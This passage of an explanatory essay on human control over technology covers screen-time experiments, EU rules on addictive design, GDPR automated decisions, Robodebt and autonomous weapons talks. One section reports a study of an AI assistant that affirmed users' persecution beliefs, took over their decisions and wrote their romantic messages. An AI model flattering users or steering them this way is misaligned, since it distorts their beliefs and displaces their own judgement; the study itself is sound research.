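Only 266 people set up the app, and only 119 kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. That is a large gap between what people planned and what they did. Some may have had trouble with the app or needed a map, so temptation was probably not the only cause.

Other trials have found smaller benefits. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly by improving concentration, and had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The limits had no significant effect on the index. Their brief also reports gains of 0.09 and about 0.05 from two earlier experiments in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram for four or five weeks. Castelo and colleagues report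 a gain in well-being of 0.45, but they divide the average change by the spread of individual changes, which can make an effect look larger. They also blocked far more than one social network.

Giving up the phone completely may be unnecessary. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a one-week German trial that assigned people to stop using their smartphones, use them one hour less a day, or carry on as usual. Both changes helped, but four months later the benefits were stronger and steadier among people who only cut down. The trial relied on people's own estimates of their use, which are known to be unreliable.

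### Platforms that users wish would disappear

Someone can use an app exactly as much as she planned and still wish it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this among American college students who used TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. They compared how much a student would need to be paid to leave a platform by herself with how much she would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone to leave together.

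An early summary of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reported that, on average, TikTok users wanted $59 to leave the platform while others in their network stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave, including themselves. For Instagram, the amounts were $47 and $10. A later version, described in Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, found that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

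These students may have perfect self-control. If all her friends arrange their evenings on Instagram, a student has a good reason to join them, and limiting her own phone use would only leave her out of their plans. Her complaint is that she has no say over the situation in which she chooses. The results come from college students, whose social lives may depend on these platforms more than most people's do. And if 60% of TikTok users would be better off without it, closing it would still take something from the other 40%.

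### Losing independent judgement to an AI assistant

Time spent is an even worse measure for the nurse's chat assistant, because she might spend five minutes asking it whether to leave her partner and then do whatever it suggests.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations of this kind among 1.5 million that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work for Anthropic, say an assistant disempowers someone to the extent that it moves her towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or actions that don't fit her values. Relying on the assistant or losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment on this definition.

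Transcripts seldom show what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another AI model rated this potential in each relevant conversation, from none to severe. In the severe cases, the assistant confirmed people's beliefs that a conspiracy was persecuting them, or people handed over many of their decisions to it. In one recurring pattern, users asked what to say to a romantic interest, received messages with emojis and instructions on when to send them, and came back for the next message.

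Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message the assistant had written and said it "wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 2,100 and of actions that didn't fit the user's values in about one in 5,600. They found no clear case of a user adopting value judgements that weren't their own.

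Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The nurse's question about her partner belongs to the relationships and lifestyle category, which was the riskiest.

These rates could be too high or too low. Human raters and the AI model usually came within one level of each other, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up most of the severe cases it reported. The rates could also be too low because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant. The study counted conversations rather than people, so it doesn't show whether a few users have many such conversations or many users have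 one each.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Perhaps they were glad to defer to the assistant, or they liked the answer before they had lived with the results. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings could unintentionally encourage these conversations. It would learn more by asking people a month later whether they still agreed with what they had done.

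### Matching the remedy to the problem

No single remedy fits a nurse who uses a device for longer than intended, a student who joins a social network because everyone else has, and a user who lets an assistant decide for her. The table compares the main proposals for feeds and social networks.

| Remedy | The problem it suits | Whom it helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that users set themselves | She knows she will overshoot and wants to be stopped | People who don't foresee their own overuse |
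| Limits or prompts that are on by default | She would like a limit but never looks for the setting | People who dismiss every prompt by reflex |
| Bans on particular features | A design keeps her watching in ways she can't easily detect or resist | People who stay because their friends are there |
| Age limits | Users are too young to have settled plans of their own, or join because their classmates have | Adults, and children who get around the rule |

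Self-set limits have the best evidence, but their design matters. A limit may do nothing if the user can lift it with a tap, but if she can't lift it at all, it may lock her out when she needs to message her sister. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned people delays of zero to 20 minutes before they could extend a limit, and plan to publish the comparison separately. A delay is meant to reduce temptation by making the user decide now whether to watch in a few minutes, so that her decision is closer to the one she would have made earlier in the day. The built-in tools on most phones let users override a limit immediately.

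**Changed defaults** would reach people who never open the settings menu. In the experiment, 89% of those offered limits set at least one that would have reduced their earlier use, whereas people rarely use the similar tools already on their phones. This suggests that prompting helps, although the surveys guided people through each step, which is more than a default would do. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2019 would have set a default limit of 30 minutes a day on social media. The nurse could have changed the limit, and her colleague who was happy with his habits would only have had to switch it off.

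**Banning features** requires a way to distinguish those that weaken self-control from those people simply enjoy, since both increase the time people spend. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether users would choose in advance to have the feature. By that test, autoplay is a problem if people would choose in the morning to turn it off but still watch what it plays that night.

The European Union has gone furthest in this direction. In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's rules for online platforms. The Commission said that endless new videos could put people into "autopilot mode", while TikTok called the findings categorically false (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission made similar accusations against Facebook and Instagram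 and told their owner, Meta, to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or risk a fine of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*).

Later in the year the Commission turned to how TikTok chooses its videos. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, from Boston 25 News, reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to recommend videos and to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want. According to *TikTok porušuje nařízení*, from the Czech channel ČT24, the Commission objects that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough because the software puts viewing time first. In terms of tracking, the feed responds to what the user does in the moment and largely ignores the reasons she would give on reflection. TikTok rejects these findings too. All the Commission's findings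 are preliminary, and the companies can respond before it decides.

American courts have addressed the same designs through claims for damages. In March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million. Allcott and colleagues' brief describes it as the first social media addiction case to reach trial, with thousands more pending. Six million dollars is very little to either company, but thousands of such awards would give them a strong reason to change their designs. New York has instead passed a law, the SAFE for Kids Act, which forbids platforms from showing algorithmically chosen feeds to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent.

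The experiments described here support the claim that many people watch more than they want to, but they don't show how much of the excess comes from any one feature. None of them removed autoplay or infinite scroll and measured what happened. If the Commission forces changes, it could require the companies to introduce them for randomly chosen users first, so researchers can compare how far users with and without them exceed their own plans.

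The reasons for **age limits** are different. A 12-year-old may not have a settled view of how much social media is good for her, so a gap between her plans and her behaviour is weaker evidence that her use is unwanted. She is also unlikely to ask for a limit. In 2024, Australia passed a law that bars children under 16 from the major platforms. Allcott and colleagues think it unclear whether no use is better for children than unregulated use, since some would lose touch with people like themselves and others might move to less regulated sites. Their experiment can't settle this because it included nobody under 18. Counting the accounts that platforms close wouldn't settle it either, because the count wouldn't show where the children went or whether they were better off.

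An age limit does address the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, because a child who stays off a platform misses less if her classmates stay off it too. Smaller groups can do the same without a national law. In an American pledge called Wait Until 8th, parents promise not to give their children smartphones until the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The promise takes effect only once ten families in the same school grade have signed. By May 2026, at least 37 states had also restricted phones in schools. Allcott and colleagues cite several studies in which such restrictions improved pupils' well-being, their academic results, or both. The restrictions were not assigned at random, so other differences between the schools or pupils compared may explain part of the improvement.

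## Applying the standard to decisions about loans, jobs and benefits

Someone whose loan application is rejected by a bank's software can't escape the decision the way a phone user can delete an app that exploits her. She may need a person with the power to review her case. Many organisations say they already employ such a person, so lawmakers have had to decide how much the reviewer must contribute before a decision counts as made by a person rather than by software.

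### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The best-known rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

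An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. Even then, she is entitled to safeguards, including the rights to give her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. So under Article 22, a human often becomes involved only after the software has decided.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. On this reading, Article 22 still applies to a bank whose employee confirms refusals without opening the files.

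### When a score is the decision

When two companies share the work, it is harder to say who makes the decision. In Germany, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, an agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. It disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

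In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence. Its reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
2. The word "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score.
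3. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically.
4. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, so the score affected applicants significantly.
5. Producing the score was therefore itself an automated decision, since the lender drew strongly on it.

The Court also worried that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation of its logic, and the bank generally couldn't give her one because it didn't have the information. This is the same failure as with the surgical robot, where the engineer understood the machine but the surgeon was responsible for it. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains.

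An article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) questioned whether a score is really a decision, and pointed out that the ruling depends on the German court's factual finding about how banks behave. Suppose one bank turns down 98 of every 100 people with low scores, while another reads their payslips and lends to 40 of every 100. The same score would be a decision at the first bank and probably not at the second. This seems right as an account of control, because whether a person decides depends on what she does with the score, but it is awkward for SCHUFA, which doesn't control what its clients do.

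### What an explanation has to contain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet, another credit agency, had assessed her automatically. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she had reason to wonder why she was refused.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment, the agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, since few people could understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency says that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's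 interests against hers. National law can't impose a general rule denying her access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

A useful explanation might tell her that she would have passed if the agency's records had shown three years at her current address instead of eight months. If she has lived there for three years, she knows what to dispute. If the records are right, she can still ask why a recent move should prevent her from getting a cheap phone contract. This gives her a small tracking test, although the agency chooses which variations to mention and might leave out an embarrassing one, such as a different postcode.

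### Whether the EU's reform has changed Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a wider reform of digital rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

National governments have been reluctant to go that far. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise text from April, describes a version that keeps the prohibition. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026) nonetheless makes the contract exception easier to use. Under its preamble, a company may automate a decision that a person could also have made. So a bank could claim that automation was necessary for its contracts without having to show that loan officers couldn't do the job.

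The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February. The two must then negotiate, so Article 22 still applies in its original form.

### Rules in Britain, the AI Act and California

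Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what counts. British applicants have therefore lost the presumption against automation, but under the new test a decision should count as solely automated if the person involved only clicks "confirm".

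Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns how developers design a system rather than who made a particular decision. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess creditworthiness, sort job applicants or determine who gets public benefits. Developers must build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

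Neither article requires a person to approve each loan. A system could comply with Article 14 because it has an excellent override function, even if the bank's staff never have time to use it. Green warned about this kind of false reassurance. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed a new timeline in May, as the Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. The duties for loans, jobs and benefits now start on 2 December 2027.

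California's law of September 2026 deals with firing decisions that AI makes alone, so employers there face much the same problem as European banks do with "solely". The state's privacy regulations have a more concrete test, which counts a person as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that automate significant decisions about people must comply by January 2027. An outsider can check more under this rule than under any of the others, though it doesn't specify how much time the analysis should take.

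### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the worst failures of automated government, used simple arithmetic rather than AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to demand that hundreds of thousands of people repay welfare benefits.

The benefits depended on how much a person earned each fortnight. For years the welfare agency had compared the earnings people reported with annual figures from the tax office, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officials looked into about 20,000 cases a year, asking each person about the difference and, where necessary, getting pay records from the employer.

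Robodebt removed most of that investigation. The agency sent letters, at times about 20,000 a week, telling people to confirm or correct their earnings online, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If people didn't reply or couldn't find their old payslips, the software calculated a debt by assuming they had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and then lost her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights she earned nothing, reported this truthfully, and received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The tax office's figure for her income that year is A$26,000. Averaging this over 26 fortnights makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She then appears to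 have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, so the software bills her for the other A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

Anyone testing the scheme for tracking could have found this by changing one fact. If she had really earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, she would have owed the A$5,850. The software would have sent her the same bill whether or not she had been honest.

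Having a person process the cases again wouldn't have been enough. Early in the scheme, staff applied the averages by hand, and those debts were no more accurate because the staff followed the same rule. Appeals didn't fix the rule either. Members of an independent tribunal repeatedly ruled against debts based on averaging, and the agency accepted these decisions without appealing but kept averaging everyone else's income.

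In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. Bernard Murphy, the federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts, and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

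In 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation, but the proposal that ministers approved the next year didn't mention the problem. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. It made 57 recommendations, including that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.

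A responsible person who understood Robodebt could have stopped it before any letters went out. The lawyers understood the legal problem but didn't run the scheme, and the people who ran it had a savings target to meet. Robodebt was therefore a failure of tracing as well as tracking. Ignorance doesn't excuse everyone, though, because the commission found that some senior officials had good reason to doubt that the scheme was lawful.

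### A checklist for the reviewer

When an organisation says that a person reviews its automated decisions, anyone judging the claim can ask five things about her.

1. **What evidence does she see?** She needs the original file and whatever the applicant has added, as well as the output. This matters more when the output is prose. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that text from a general-purpose AI model can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because it may leave out or overstress evidence. They are writing about the police, and their paper hasn't been through peer review, but a benefits officer who reads only a fluent summary of a claim has the same problem.

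2. **How much time does she have?** If she gets through 240 cases in an eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each. If a careful colleague needs 12 minutes to read a file, she can't be reading them.

3. **Can she depart from the output?** She should be able to do so without asking permission or harming her own prospects. She also needs a way to get a faulty rule changed. An official who can only correct one Robodebt bill at a time leaves everyone else's in place.

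4. **How often does she depart from it, and in which cases?** The organisation should record her reasons, so that someone can check whether she was right.

5. **How can the person affected reach her?** The letter should explain which facts led to the decision and how to contact someone who can change it. A tester can ring the number and find out who answers. Robodebt's early letters left out the number of the helpline that dealt with these cases. An agency should also stop collecting a debt while somebody reviews it.

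If the reviewer lacks evidence, time or authority, the software is making the decision, even if her signature is on it.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Organisations often cite how rarely their reviewers overrule the software. A low rate does not prove that the software is good, as managers assume, or that the reviewers are inattentive, as critics assume. Two hypothetical benefit offices illustrate this. Each decides 10,000 claims, and reviewers change 1% of the results in each.

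| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the software | 120 | 1,000 |
| Results that reviewers change | 100 | 100 |
| Changes that correct a mistake | 95 | 60 |
| Changes that introduce a mistake | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 30 | 980 |

Office A has good software and alert reviewers, while Office B has bad software and reviewers who miss nearly all its mistakes. The override rate can't distinguish them because it leaves out how often the software is wrong. To find that out, each office could have experienced officials decide 300 random claims afresh, without seeing the software's answer. They should find about four mistakes in Office A and about 30 in Office B. This check is harder to apply to hiring, where two sensible managers may disagree about the same candidate without either being mistaken.

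A high override rate isn't reassuring either, since reviewers may be replacing sound results with their own prejudices. The rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as a new rule requiring reviewers to write a report on every override.

How often loan officers follow a score is evidence of whether they are making the decisions. If a bank refuses almost everyone with a low score, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the score itself counts as the decision, however accurate it is. But the officers might be considering each application independently and agreeing with the score. The bank could test this by having them decide some applications before they see the score and others after. If they often disagree with scores they haven't seen but hardly ever with scores they have, the score is determining their decisions.

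## Applying the standard to weapons that select their own targets

People whom Robodebt billed by mistake could appeal, and the government eventually agreed to refund them. An appeal can't help someone a weapon has killed by mistake, so any human control over the weapon has to come before it fires.

Roughly speaking, once someone activates an autonomous weapon, perhaps by launching it towards an area, its software compares sensor data with a stored description of a target, such as the shape of a tank. If the match is close enough, the weapon attacks without anyone approving the strike. The person who activated it may therefore not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains in its report on United Nations talks about these weapons. She knows only what kind of target it will attack and what limits she has set. A remotely piloted drone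 isn't autonomous in this sense if its pilot picks every target, and a weapon can be autonomous without using any AI.

### Which weapons count

According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), autonomous weapons differ from others in that they can select a target without human intervention. But a commander can choose her targets more or less precisely. She might send a missile against three tanks she has seen on a bridge and let it determine which one to hit, or she might send it to destroy any tank it finds in a valley.

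A group of government experts dealt with this problem in September 2026, under a 1980 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated the group's understanding for the record. A weapon counts as autonomous if the people planning an attack give it a category of target and let it determine which members to attack, but not if they have themselves identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. The missile sent to the bridge would therefore probably not count, while the one sent to the valley would.

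The group didn't adopt proposals from some delegations to base the definition on the designers' intent or the weapon's main function. In den Bosch said that what matters is what the system can do. This seems wise, because otherwise a manufacturer could avoid the rules by calling a weapon that picks its own targets a surveillance drone. But capability is hard for an outsider to check, since a software update can add it overnight.

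### Deciding on each attack or planning beforehand

The main philosophical dispute is about when a person has to decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe two sides. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who has long argued for a ban on autonomous weapons, and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks that careful planning can be enough. He argues that commanders who follow NATO's existing procedures for selecting targets and choosing the means of attack will launch autonomous weapons only where the weapons will behave as intended. A commander who launches one elsewhere has made a culpable decision, and we can blame her for what follows. Roorda concludes that in both cases people remain in control and somebody is responsible.

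Roorda's argument leaves out a third possibility, that a commander follows every procedure and is still wrong about what the weapon will do, because the procedure relied on her understanding of it. In that case nobody made a culpable decision, which is the situation that worried Sparrow. Even when a commander is to blame for launching a weapon into the wrong place, blaming her doesn't give her control over it once it is there.

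Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an attack from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that commanders can do so now. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who lists what a general would have to consider before using a weapon that selects its own targets. She would need to know how accurate and powerful it is compared with weapons that people operate, and whether it can comply with the laws of war in the place where she would use it. She would also have to judge whether the mission might need closer supervision, whether her staff could switch the weapon off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators were trained. An official procedure that requires her to assess all of this doesn't give her the ability to do it.

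They also agree with Asaro about the weapons available in 2018, when they were writing. They argue that a robot that started attacks without supervision in a changing, disorderly place would be outside meaningful human control, because it couldn't distinguish ordinary civilians from civilians who seem to have joined the fighting.

Both sides are partly right, because whether a person controls the attack depends on what could change between their decision and the strike. Suppose a commander approves an attack on a parked tank at six in the morning and the weapon arrives at noon. By then the crew may have surrendered, or a family may be sheltering beside the tank. If the weapon would detect such a change and hold its fire, or if no such change could happen there, the commander still controls the attack. Otherwise, someone has to check again closer to the strike.

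### A ship's gun and a drone over a town

Commanders can reduce what might change by limiting how they use a weapon. A 2023 expert report recommended adequate training and limits on the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). The table applies such limits, plus supervision, to two invented weapons.

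| | Ship's missile defence | Drone searching a town |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Objects flying towards the ship at over 200 metres per second | People who seem to be carrying a rifle |
| Area | Within two kilometres of the ship, on the open sea | The whole town |
| Duration | While the captain expects an attack, for an hour at most before she must renew the order | Six hours |
| Supervision | An officer watches the radar and can switch the gun off | An operator receives a report after each strike |

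The ship's captain doesn't know which missile the gun will shoot at or exactly when, but she knows where it will shoot and that hardly anything except a missile fits the gun's target description. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second crosses the last two kilometres in under seven seconds. An officer who had to approve each shot would have little information beyond the radar signal the gun already uses, and the missile might hit the ship before the officer decided.

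We can test the gun for tracking by changing one fact at a time. A light aircraft with a broken radio flies towards the ship at 60 metres per second, and the gun correctly ignores it. A friendly fighter jet returns at 280 metres per second, and the gun fires. So the gun fails the test, but the captain can deal with the fault by ordering pilots to approach slowly or by switching the gun off while they land. The officer's supervision is useful mostly before an attack, when she can see aircraft coming and has minutes to react. With those precautions, there is a good case that the gun is under human control, provided the captain knows about the fault.

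The drone is much harder to defend. A rifle doesn't make someone a fighter, since a police officer or a farmer may carry one. A fighter who is surrendering may still have his rifle on his back. The legally relevant facts are what people are doing and what they intend, and these can change within seconds.

Even with good software, the drone could attack mostly the wrong people. Suppose it scans 5,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters, and that it correctly identifies 95% of the fighters but mistakes 1% of everyone else for fighters. It will then select 19 fighters and about 50 other people, so more than 70% of those it attacks will be people it should have left alone.

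Tighter limits would help. If the commander confined the drone for ten minutes to one street where 20 fighters and 80 other people were present, it would select the same 19 fighters and about one other person. But she could choose that street only if somebody had already found out that the fighters were there, so the limit works because a person has done most of the identifying. It also doesn't protect the fighter who drops his rifle in the ninth minute, and killing even one bystander in ten minutes may still be unacceptable.

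If the operator had to study live video and approve each attack, she might prevent many of these deaths. The drone would then only suggest targets, and how many deaths she prevented would depend on how carefully she checked the video.

### How the proposed wordings differ

Article 36 wanted a person to start every individual attack, so the drone clearly fails its standard. On a strict reading, the ship's gun fails too, unless switching it on counts as starting an attack.

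The American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a more flexible standard in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Under this standard, operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. Developers should design and test the weapon, and armies should train its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively. The captain could meet this standard without approving each shot, but the drone's operator couldn't, because she doesn't know enough about the people it will attack.

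In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would let armies use other autonomous weapons only against things that are military objectives by nature, such as warships and missiles. A house wouldn't qualify, because it becomes a military objective only if, for example, soldiers fire from it. The rule would allow the gun but not the drone, however accurate the drone became. Anyone who thinks that a machine's decision to kill violates dignity will welcome that result. Someone who cares only about errors may think the ban goes too far, but it has a practical advantage. Because the rule depends on the target, nobody has to measure how much human control is enough.

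The US defence department's Directive 3000.09 instead requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgement is a weaker requirement than control, because a commander can exercise excellent judgement in launching a weapon and still be unable to change what it does if she learns something new. The directive doesn't set one level for every weapon, and American officials have defended this flexibility. It makes sense for the ship's gun, where approving every shot would be useless. For the drone, though, the phrase sets no standard until someone specifies the level, and under a national policy the department itself does that.

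The directive does treat the two cases differently in one respect. It requires a special review by senior officials for most autonomous weapons. It exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against incoming objects, but that exemption wouldn't cover a drone that hunted people.

The current version of the directive dates from January 2023, and *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) still cites it. The department can amend the directive without a vote in Congress, so anyone relying on the wording should check for a later version.

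### Approving a target in 20 seconds

Someone could meet a requirement that a person decide on each attack while barely looking, like the operator who presses her button whenever a light comes on. The best-known allegation of something similar in a real war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that used AI to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The magazine also reported that the army knew the system used to mark targets was wrong in about 10% of cases. If both accounts are right, about 100 of every 1,000 people marked were marked by mistake, and checking that each person was a man would have saved only the women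 among them.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, that it didn't use AI to identify militants, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The rules may well have required this, but officers could have failed to follow them, as happened with Uber's rules on phones in the Tempe crash. However, the officers' account comes from a few anonymous people and may not describe how every unit worked. Records of how long officers spent on each target and how often they rejected one would do much to settle the dispute.

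Lavender wasn't an autonomous weapon, because it didn't fire anything. According to the officers, people made a near-time decision about each attack, but those decisions did almost nothing to protect anyone. Asaro's requirement therefore needs to include the conditions for effective oversight, above all enough time and information to reject a target. It is often hard to tell whether people had either. As Anews notes, public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

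### The experts' text of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch summarised it the following week at a meeting to prepare for the treaty's review conference. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. He said it also includes measures on responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce risk that are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

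The word "meaningful" is missing from that formula, as it already was from the human-control clause in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft *Rolling Text* (December 2025), which referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a side event at the September session whose title mentioned "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

Other changes probably matter more than that word. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on weakening the text. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate similarly complained that a few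 delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

Without the ethical considerations, control is mainly a means of obeying the laws of war. A government that believed its weapon already obeyed them could argue that the weapon needed very little further control, and an objection based on dignity would have no obvious place in the text. The lost references to predictability and traceability would have supported something close to the tracing condition. The requirement that people can understand a weapon's effects still supports part of that condition, but a government could claim to meet it by issuing a manual that commanders don't have time to read.

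Governments also disagree about what they have accepted. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On her reading, which is close to Roorda's position, a weapon may act by itself within mission parameters a person has authorised beforehand, at least for functions such as navigation and self-protection. Campaigners who want a person to decide on each attack can't rely on this text to require it.

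### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations.

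The conference ended early on the Saturday with a new mandate for the expert group, covering 2027 and 2028. The group will develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 it will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol to the convention or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. She acknowledged that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

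Russia had explained its position in September, when its delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. He accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does, which may be true of some weapons, such as the ship's gun. But if each state defines control for itself, no other state can hold it to a definition.

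The United States and Israel also opposed the proposed treaty negotiations, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) cites an Associated Press report that campaigners blamed major military powers, including Russia and the United States, for resisting stronger language.

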